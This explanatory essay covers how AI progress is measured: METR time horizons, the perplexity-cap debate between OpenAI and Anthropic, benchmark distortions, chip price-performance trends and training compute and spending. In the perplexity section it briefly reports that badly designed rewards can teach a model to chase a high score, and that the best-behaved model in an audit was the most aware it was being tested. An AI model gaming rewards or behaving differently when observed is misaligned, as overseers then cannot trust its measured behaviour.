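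The human times also have errors. The professionals start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire, so METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert who knew the project would need. Leaving out failed attempts makes the times for the hardest tasks too short, since the people who would have taken longest often give up.

The more serious problem in 2026 is a shortage of long tasks. METR began warning on May 8, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model often fails. If the model succeeds at nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of results. The estimate of about 12 hours that surprised Ajeya Cotra early in the year was already very imprecise. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle,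 but METR's set of tasks limits what it can measure, and models have reached that limit much as they did on MMLU.

METR also doesn't test every model. In May its page had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so a gap in the series may only mean that METR hadn't tested the models released in that period.

For models with time horizons well below 16 hours, the time horizon is better than the ECI for judging what kind of job AI can do. You can't judge that from an ECI of 150 unless you know other models' scores.

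### Perplexity

Researchers can also score a language model without writing test questions, by measuring its pretraining loss. A developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token of a text, and the loss measures how badly it does this on text held back from training. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

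On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity figures and proposed perplexity as a shared measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that developers' other methods mostly put that intelligence to use. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91 and a model that had started producing groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms of perplexity, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

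Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called more broadly for such limits on November 30.

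Perplexity doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training, when a model may already have abilities that nobody has thought to test.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first, which matters most for measurement, is that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply.

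| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to about 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability, not a maximum.

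Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity curve moved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Anyone who relied on perplexity alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress perplexity misses in open-weight reasoning models, whose developers publish their parameters. Among models with equal perplexity before reinforcement learning, the ECI rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. It made no difference whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or mixed text. This suggests that perplexity captures only about half of recent progress, though closed models may differ.

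Losses are even harder to compare between companies, because each company uses its own text and units. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, far below OpenAI's, but only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Even on the same text, the way a model splits words into tokens changes its loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this particular problem. Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a change in how its models split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

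Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate the figure. Under a cap, a company would want its loss to look worse than it is, and it could do that with little downside, for example by changing how the training program adjusts its step size at the end of training. Customers don't pay for a low loss, but to look worse on an index like the ECI, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They support the proposal anyway, provided that competent outsiders check the training.

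The third objection is that a cap on pretraining could make models less safe. It would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Kaplan cites an automated audit of four Claude models trained at about the same time, in which the larger ones behaved better. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most aware that it was being tested.

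Perplexity remains useful for following one developer's pretraining on a fixed text. As a measure of general capability it leaves out too much.

### What distorts a level and what distorts a trend

Any error in a measure of capability makes the measured level wrong, but only an error that grows or shrinks over time also makes the trend wrong. Someone checking a claim about the speed of progress therefore needs to ask whether the error has changed over the period.

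The most familiar error is training aimed at the test. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it better at anything else. If this adds 5 points to every model's ECI, all the levels are too high, but the yearly rise is correct. If it adds 2 points to one year's models and 6 to the next year's, 4 points of the second year's apparent progress are false. Testing effort matters in the same way. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models as released to the public, which could make Claude's lead look bigger than it is.

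Test makers also prefer tasks that a program can score. METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and in follow-up studies METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when judged on the whole result instead of by an algorithm. This affects the measured level of capability, but the trend may be more reliable, since METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different time horizons. However, reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer. If developers concentrate on such tasks, the performance gap between them and other work will widen, and benchmark trends will overstate general progress.

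The hardest problem is that capability has no natural scale. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same amount of improvement as the step from 150 to 160. The size of those steps depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the scores just as well. Time has natural units, but that doesn't help much. If each extra hour of horizon meant the same gain in capability, the jump from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress AI had made before it, which hardly anyone believes. Epoch AI therefore takes the logarithm of the horizon before looking for a trend. Perplexity is no better as a scale, since nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at 0.76.

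This problem has little effect on rankings, but it distorts trends, especially claims that progress has sped up. Lewis adds that benchmark makers design tests to separate the models of the day, so the tests change as the models do. If new tests cover a narrower range of ability than old ones, slow progress can look steady. The fitting method can correct for this only by assuming that all benchmarks follow the same curve and differ only in difficulty and slope. Because the ECI and the time horizon both depend on tests made this way, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

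Lewis goes too far in calling this a counsel of despair. Choosing another curve changes the fine detail more than the broad shape, as Lewis accepts, so a large change of pace that shows up on several quite different measures deserves to be taken seriously. You can also answer some questions just by ranking models. To find how long a cheap model takes to match last year's best one, or how much less computing a developer now needs to reach the same score, you have to know when two models are equally capable, but not how far apart any others are.

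## Measuring how much computing a dollar buys

Hardware is the easiest of the three inputs to measure, because manufacturers publish the speed of their chips and analysts know roughly what buyers pay. Even so, estimates of the yearly increase in computing per dollar range from about 26% to 49%. Over a decade, those rates compound to 10-fold and 54-fold gains. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts.

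The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose the kind of work, such as training a language model, and find the speed the chip sustains on it.
2. Divide that speed by the price, in dollars of a fixed year.
3. Compare the result only with figures that use the same number format, the same kind of price and the same parts of the machine.

Nvidia's H100, which dominated AI chip sales in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training uses between 20% and 70% of a chip's peak, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). At 40%, the H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Epoch AI puts its 2025 price at $26,000, so a dollar buys about 15 billion FLOP a second, or 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP over a year of continuous use.

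### Where the extra speed came from

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits, doubles on each chip about every two years. Shrinking transistors used to let chipmakers fit more arithmetic circuits in the same area and also run each circuit faster, because smaller transistors needed less voltage and gave off less heat. Intel's Pentium Pro, a leading processor of 1997, ran at 200 million clock cycles a second, and by the mid-2000s the Pentium 4 ran at over 3 billion.

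Then clock speeds stopped rising. A faster clock at the same voltage would have overheated the chip, and engineers could no longer lower the voltage much because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. Epoch AI found no significant change in clock speed among 42 AI chips from 2010 to 2023. The fastest ran at about 2.2 billion cycles a second, slower than the old Pentium 4. Since the mid-2000s, chips have gained nearly all their extra speed by doing more in each cycle.

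Graphics processors (GPUs) were the first big step. A general-purpose processor needs a lot of circuitry to handle programs that branch often, whereas a GPU has far more arithmetic units and applies one instruction to many numbers at once. Nvidia and its rivals designed GPUs to colour the pixels of video games, but they also suit neural networks, because most of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. A GPU can calculate many entries of the result at the same time. *Benchmarking Contemporary Deep Learning Hardware and Frameworks* (2019) describes an early test on handwritten digits in which a gaming card ran neural networks 3.3 times as fast as a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

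In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per cycle. Each of the first tensor cores did 64 of each per cycle, enough to multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). On the V100, the first chip to have them, tensor cores raised the 16-bit speed from 3.1 × 10¹³ to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a factor of four.

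Chips also gained speed by using shorter numbers. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits. A 16-bit number holds about three, which is enough for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, take less memory and move faster around the chip, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI found that chips did on average 8 times as many operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 13 times as many in 8-bit. For the H100 the figures were 15 and 30. These ratios reflect not only shorter numbers but also the tensor cores' matrix circuits and Nvidia's decision to optimise the chip for such work.

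Developers can't repeat this gain many times. The number formats used in AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and most of the easy gains were gone by 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. Manufacturing equipment also limits a single piece of silicon to about 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, joins two pieces into one chip to get round this limit, but the buyer pays for both.

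### Five machines since 1997

The table starts with Loki, a cluster of 16 Pentium Pro processors that researchers at Los Alamos built from ordinary PC parts for about $50,000. Deep Blue can't be the starting point because IBM never sold it and its chess chips did few floating-point operations (FLOP). Prices are in 2025 dollars, and speeds are peak speeds.

| Year | Machine | Number format | FLOP a second | Price | FLOP a second per dollar | Yearly gain since the row above |
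|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Loki | 64-bit | 3.2 × 10⁹ | about $100,000 | 3.2 × 10⁴ | – |
| 2006 | GeForce 8800 GTX | 32-bit | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | about $970 | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 182% |
| 2016 | P100 | 16-bit | 1.9 × 10¹³ | about $7,700 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 21% |
| 2023 | H100 | 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | about $32,500 | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ | 43% |
| 2025 | GB300 | 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | about $42,000 | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ | 40% |

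The last four machines are Nvidia chips or cards. The GB300 is from the Blackwell generation. Its price is based on Epoch AI's estimate that it costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, adjusted for inflation.

Price-performance rose about 1.9 million-fold over the 28 years the table covers, an average of 67% a year. But if the table started in 2006, the average would be 31%.

The 1997 to 2006 jump is partly an artefact of comparing different kinds of hardware. Loki was a complete computer that could run any program in 64-bit arithmetic. The GeForce was a gaming card that needed a PC, handled shorter numbers and was awkward to use for anything but graphics until Nvidia released its CUDA programming tools in 2007. The 21% for the next decade is too low because it compares a gaming card with a data-centre chip, the P100, and gaming cards give more speed per dollar. The rates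 for the last two rows are the most reliable because they compare data-centre chips using the same number format.

### The current rate, and the older one

Epoch AI's headline figure is a gain of 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. It covers 24 types of chip and does not follow any single product. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

price-performance = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

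where each sum runs over the types of chip. Performance is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so a billion 16-bit operations count the same as four billion 4-bit ones.

Price-performance grew very unevenly. Until mid-2024, most of the money went to the H100 and the similar H200, and price-performance rose only 6% a year. Then buyers moved to Blackwell chips, which made up nearly four-fifths of spending by the end of 2025, and price-performance grew at close to 100% a year. A smooth exponential describes this growth poorly. The fitted trend is 49% a year, but from the first quarter to the last, price-performance rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, which is 40% a year.

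Part of the recent rise also depends on 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI rates the GB300 as giving 32% more computing per dollar than the GB200, an earlier Blackwell chip, yet lists the same peak 16-bit speed for both. The GB300's advantage is in very short number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, from the same generation, is 3.1 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit; the usual ratio is two. If we count the GB300 at its 16-bit speed, the average for the last quarter of 2025 falls by about 18%, and annualized growth since the first quarter falls from 40% to roughly 31%. Companies get the full benefit when they serve models in 4-bit arithmetic but none when they train in 16-bit.

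An older Epoch AI estimate, from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), was a gain of about 30% a year. It followed leading data-centre chips from one release to the next, counted each chip's price as one-eighth of the price of an eight-chip server, and corrected for inflation with an index of producer prices. The 49% figure uses the price of the chip alone, corrects with consumer prices, and follows the average dollar spent, so it rises when buyers switch to better chips that already exist. Because the two estimates measure different things, the gap between them doesn't show that hardware progress sped up after 2024.

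Estimates for complete systems are lower still. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the speed of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and the cost of their hardware doubled every year. Speed thus grew 2.52-fold a year, which implies that speed per dollar grew 26% a year.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
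| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs of all kinds, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% |
| Epoch AI | Chips used for AI, 32-bit | 2010–2023 | 39% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% |
| Rahman | Leading chips with their servers | up to 2024 | 30% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Whole AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 26% |
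| Epoch AI | All AI chips sold, any format | 2023–2025 | 49% |

Half the gap between the 41% and the 49% arises because Epoch AI adjusted prices for inflation and Del Sozzo and colleagues did not. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's figure is 45%, and the remaining gap of four points is well within the uncertainty. The 41% also includes a one-off gain from the switch to 16-bit speeds, because Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016 and the paper uses their 32-bit speeds for those years.

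### Errors that change the answer

Comparing one chip's achieved speed with another's peak speed can more than double the apparent gain. The GB300's peak is 2.5 times the H100's peak, but about 6 times the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second that an H100 might sustain in training.

The gap between peak and achieved speed can be much larger when a model is running. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* considers 20 H100s running a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. To produce one token, the chips need about 0.05 milliseconds for the arithmetic but 27 milliseconds to read the parameters from memory, so they run at about 0.2% of their peak speed. Companies avoid most of this waste by answering many users at once, so each read of the parameters serves all of them.

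A measure based on FLOP alone misses any improvement in memory. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but it reads memory at 4.8 trillion bytes a second instead of 3.35 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. That makes it up to 43% faster for work limited by memory speed. Over the long run, however, memory speed per dollar rose only 7.8% a year among the Nvidia chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, compared with 41% for 16-bit arithmetic. Applying the arithmetic trend to the cost of running models may therefore be far too optimistic, unless software or better connections between chips make up the difference.

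Another easy mistake is to compare chips' speeds in different number formats. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips reports that the H100 provides 17 times as much computing per dollar as the P100, at launch prices of $34,000 and $5,700 respectively. With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, the ratio is about 9. Comparing the H100's 16-bit speed with the P100's 32-bit speed gives almost 18, which is probably where the 17 comes from. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has the same problem. It states that GPUs become 25 times as fast every five years, or 90% faster each year, but Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones.

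Nvidia's specifications can also include a doubling of speed that applies only when at least half the numbers in a matrix are zero, in a particular pattern. Counting it would raise Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit trend from 41% a year to 50%.

Rental prices can't be compared directly with purchase prices. In a 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated purchase prices for chips that companies only rent out by subtracting 40% from the rent for the cloud provider's profit and adding up what remained over two years. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that leaves $1.50 an hour over 17,520 hours, or about $26,300. Assuming four years of rent instead doubles the estimate to about $52,600. Four years is realistic, since developers were still training frontier models on leading chips a median of 3.9 years after release.

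Even purchase prices aren't always comparable, because some include a large profit and others don't. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but prices Google's TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers. Google has mostly kept TPUs for its own data centres and cloud customers. On that basis, the TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and the GB300 gives 2.3 times as much. Some of the TPU's lead comes from Nvidia's profit margin. If companies shift spending from Nvidia's chips to TPUs, measured price-performance will rise even if no chip gets better.

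Chip prices also leave out the cost of servers, networks and buildings, as Epoch AI notes in its sales data. Suppose an old chip costs $10,000 and needs $10,000 of other equipment, and a new chip is twice as fast for the same price but needs $20,000 of other equipment. Speed per dollar spent on chips has doubled, but speed per dollar spent on the whole system has risen by only a third.

### Computing per watt

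Electricity costs less than the chip, but it isn't negligible. An H100 draws about 700 watts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) multiplies chip power by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment, which brings the total to about 1,750 watts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for four years of continuous use costs about $4,900, or 19% of the 2025 purchase price.

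The energy efficiency of leading AI hardware seems to be improving by around 30% a year, which is a safer estimate than 40%. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which fits a rate of 40%. The group's November 2026 overview also gives 40%, but its doubling time of 2.7 years implies only 29%. Stanford HAI's figure of a 10-fold gain in a decade works out to 26% a year. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year.

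Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become, but current chips are still far from that limit. *GATE* estimates that chips could reach at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10¹², roughly 200 times less. If efficiency improved by 30% a year, chips would take about 20 years to reach the limit.

### Is hardware progress accelerating?

Growth in the amount of computing a dollar buys has probably slowed over the long run. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, estimated in 2020 that computing per dollar doubled roughly every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but took three to four years to double from about 2008 to 2018. Growth since 2016 has been faster than in that slow decade, helped by tensor cores and number formats that use fewer bits, but it hasn't returned to the earlier pace.

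*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Its curve, fitted to data going back to the early twentieth century, gives a current doubling time of about 0.93 years, or growth of 111% a year. Even Epoch AI's 49% is less than half of that. A curve fitted over such a long period can bend upward because of changes that happened decades ago, so it is weak evidence about whether growth is still speeding up.

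The rapid rise since mid-2024 is better evidence for acceleration, but it comes from a single change of chip generation. When a better chip replaces an older one over 18 months, price-performance rises quickly and then levels off, even if each generation brings the same gain.

Prices for 2026 can't yet settle the question. Epoch AI's dashboard still gave 49% a year in November, but the underlying series stops at the end of 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Epoch AI reports that prices of high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component of an AI chip, spiked early in 2026. The chips have kept improving, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful.

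Nvidia's next generation of chips will be a better test of whether hardware progress is speeding up. From the H100 to the GB300, 16-bit speed per dollar roughly doubled in two years. Rubin, the generation Nvidia planned to follow Blackwell, would have to double it again in clearly less than two years to suggest faster progress.

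## Counting the computing power and money that go into AI

Training compute has grown partly because chips have improved and partly because developers have bought far more of them and run them for longer. Separating these causes requires an estimate of the compute used to train each model, which developers of the most capable models rarely publish.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

One method starts from the model. To process a token, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. This gives the approximation used earlier:

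Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, to try both. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

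6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta also reported using 30.84 million hours of H100 time, equal to 16,384 chips running for 78 days. That is 1.11 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed and a utilisation of 40%, close to what Meta measured:

(1.11 × 10¹¹) × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second figure is 16% higher, perhaps because the chip-hours include some work outside the main run. The two figures agree well by the standards of this subject. If we knew the chip-hours but had to guess the utilisation at between 30% and 50%, the estimate would range from 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, the chip time would cost about $77 million.

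Many newer models are sparse, meaning each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula based on parameters should count only those. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters but uses roughly 30 billion for each token. With 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full trillion parameters would give an estimate more than 30 times too high.

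For reinforcement learning, multiplying chip-hours by the utilisation typical of pretraining overstates the computing done. The model has to generate attempts at a task before it can be trained on them, and generating a token takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter. Generation also uses chips inefficiently, because they spend much of the time reading memory.

It also isn't always clear what to count. When a large model generates training text for a smaller one, people who track training compute don't agree on whether the smaller model's total should include the computing used to train the larger one.

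### Growth since 1997

Before about 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law. This estimate comes from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022), which covers notable systems going back to the 1950s. Researchers mostly trained on whatever computers they had, so the compute they used grew about as fast as chips improved.

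Those runs used very little computing power. Epoch AI lists a language model that Johns Hopkins University published in 2010 at 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would do that much computation in a little over two minutes.

The pace changed with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Sevilla and colleagues found that computing power doubled about every six months from the early 2010s. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months.

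Doubling every 20 months for 13 years multiplies computing power by about 220, and growing 4.4-fold a year for the next 16 years multiplies it by about another 20 billion. Combined, the two trends give a rough total of 12.6 orders of magnitude since Deep Blue, only 2.3 of which came before 2010.

The best-known estimate of growth in training compute has also held up the worst. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. This is the source of the 300,000-fold increase that Hernandez and Brown later used. The series began with AlexNet, trained on two gaming cards, and ended about five years later with AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo trained on a very large number of specialised chips. Much of the growth was a one-time increase that came from companies discovering that large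 runs were worth paying for.

Growth this fast also could not have lasted long. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending on the largest run would have had to grow about 8-fold a year to keep up. At that rate, if the largest run cost $1 million in 2018, the largest in 2023 would have cost over $30 billion.

| Systems counted | Period | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
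| Notable systems (Sevilla and colleagues) | 1950s–2010 | 20 months | 1.5 |
| Notable systems (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2010–2022 | 6 months | 4 |
| Unusually large models (Sevilla and colleagues) | late 2015–2022 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Largest training runs (OpenAI) | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 |
| AI models in general (Epoch AI) | since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4 |
| Frontier language models (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 |

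The rates for the years since 2010 run from 2.3-fold to 11.5-fold, and much of that spread comes from which systems are counted. Around late 2015, companies began training models with 10 to 100 times more computing than was usual. If you count those models separately, the computing used to train them starts very high and then grows slowly. If you count only the record-breakers from a few years either side of the jump, as OpenAI did, the jump becomes part of the trend.

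Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute is growing 5-fold a year, based on language models that ranked among the top five by training compute. On this trend, training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which matches a little under six years of 5-fold growth. The difference between 5-fold and 4.4-fold is too small to show that growth sped up again after 2020, especially as the two estimates count different models.

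### How much of the growth is bought

Training compute grows 5-fold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold, so each dollar buys about 1.43 times as much computing as it did the year before.

Counted in doublings, the growth divides as follows:

- Training compute: log₂ 5 = 2.32 doublings a year
- Spending: log₂ 3.5 = 1.81 doublings, or 78% of the total
- Computing per dollar: log₂ 1.43 = 0.51 doublings, or 22%

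After five years at these rates, a developer would be spending about 525 times as much on a run and getting about 6 times as much computing per dollar.

The 1.43 is a remainder, so it includes anything else that changes what a dollar of training buys, such as better utilisation or a discount from a cloud provider, both of which raise it. Direct estimates of price-performance growth are a safer starting point. They range from 26% to 49% a year, which puts hardware's share of the doublings between 14% and 25%. On any of these figures, spending accounts for at least three-quarters of the doublings. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

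Growth before 2010 was very different because nearly all of it came from better chips. A company can raise its budget much faster than engineers can improve a chip, but it can also stop raising it.

### Research budgets and final runs

The cost of training a model normally means the cost of its final training run. Before that run, researchers test many ideas on smaller models, and most of those ideas fail. After it, the company pays to run the model for customers. A company's total spending on computing covers all three.

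The final training run is a small part of the spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including final runs. It puts the cost of training Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around $500 million, about a tenth of that amount. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's 2024 computing went to experiments rather than to final runs or serving users.

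The compute used in the final training run is the right figure for studying how a model's capability depends on compute. The research budget is more useful for estimating how much effort went into finding better methods, since a company can't find them without experiments. If a company moves chips from final runs to experiments, its final-run compute falls even though its total effort hasn't.

Estimates of research budgets can depend heavily on accounting assumptions. The $5 billion includes $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on computing to train models. The other $2 billion is the purchase price Epoch AI inferred from a $1 billion accounting charge for research computing. Companies usually spread the cost of chips over several years, and Epoch AI assumed two. Assuming four would make the purchase price $4 billion and the total $7 billion. Epoch AI projected $9 billion for 2025, so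 the research budget would grow 1.8-fold under the two-year assumption and 1.3-fold under the four-year one.

OpenAI's total computing bill was growing faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* reports that OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 would exceed $15 billion, about three times that of 2024. These numbers aren't fully consistent, because a third of $15 billion is $5 billion, which would leave nothing in 2024 for running ChatGPT. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's spending on serving users grew faster than its spending on research, so the 3-fold growth probably overstates the growth in research spending.

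Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company had to disclose its finances when it filed to sell shares to the public. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and added its third-quarter results a week later.

| Period | Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion |
| January–September 2025 | $4.38 billion |
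| January–September 2026 | $18.81 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $9.86 billion |

The 2025 total comes from Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, and the figures for shorter periods come from Sacra's *Anthropic*. The 2023 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which finds that Anthropic's spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. The table shows similar growth for Anthropic, whose spending grew 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, or 4.1-fold a year. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025.

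Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion in a year, 91 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Dividing the quarterly figure by the 2023 total gives only a 23-fold increase, because it compares three months with twelve.

Spending also grew faster than the computing it bought. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5.0 billion of third-quarter spending went on short-term contracts, which cost much more than Anthropic's multi-year ones. If the short-term price were twice the usual one, Anthropic's total spending that quarter would have bought only as much computing as $7.4 billion usually buys. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, so spending rose 76% by the third, partly because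 Anthropic paid a higher price.

The third-quarter figure covers more than serving customers, as Sacra points out, but it isn't all research either. The most recent split is Epoch AI's estimate, based on press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on running models for users in 2025. On those figures, research took 60% of the computing. The combined $6.8 billion is 7% below the $7.33 billion in the filing, which is close for an estimate built on leaked projections.

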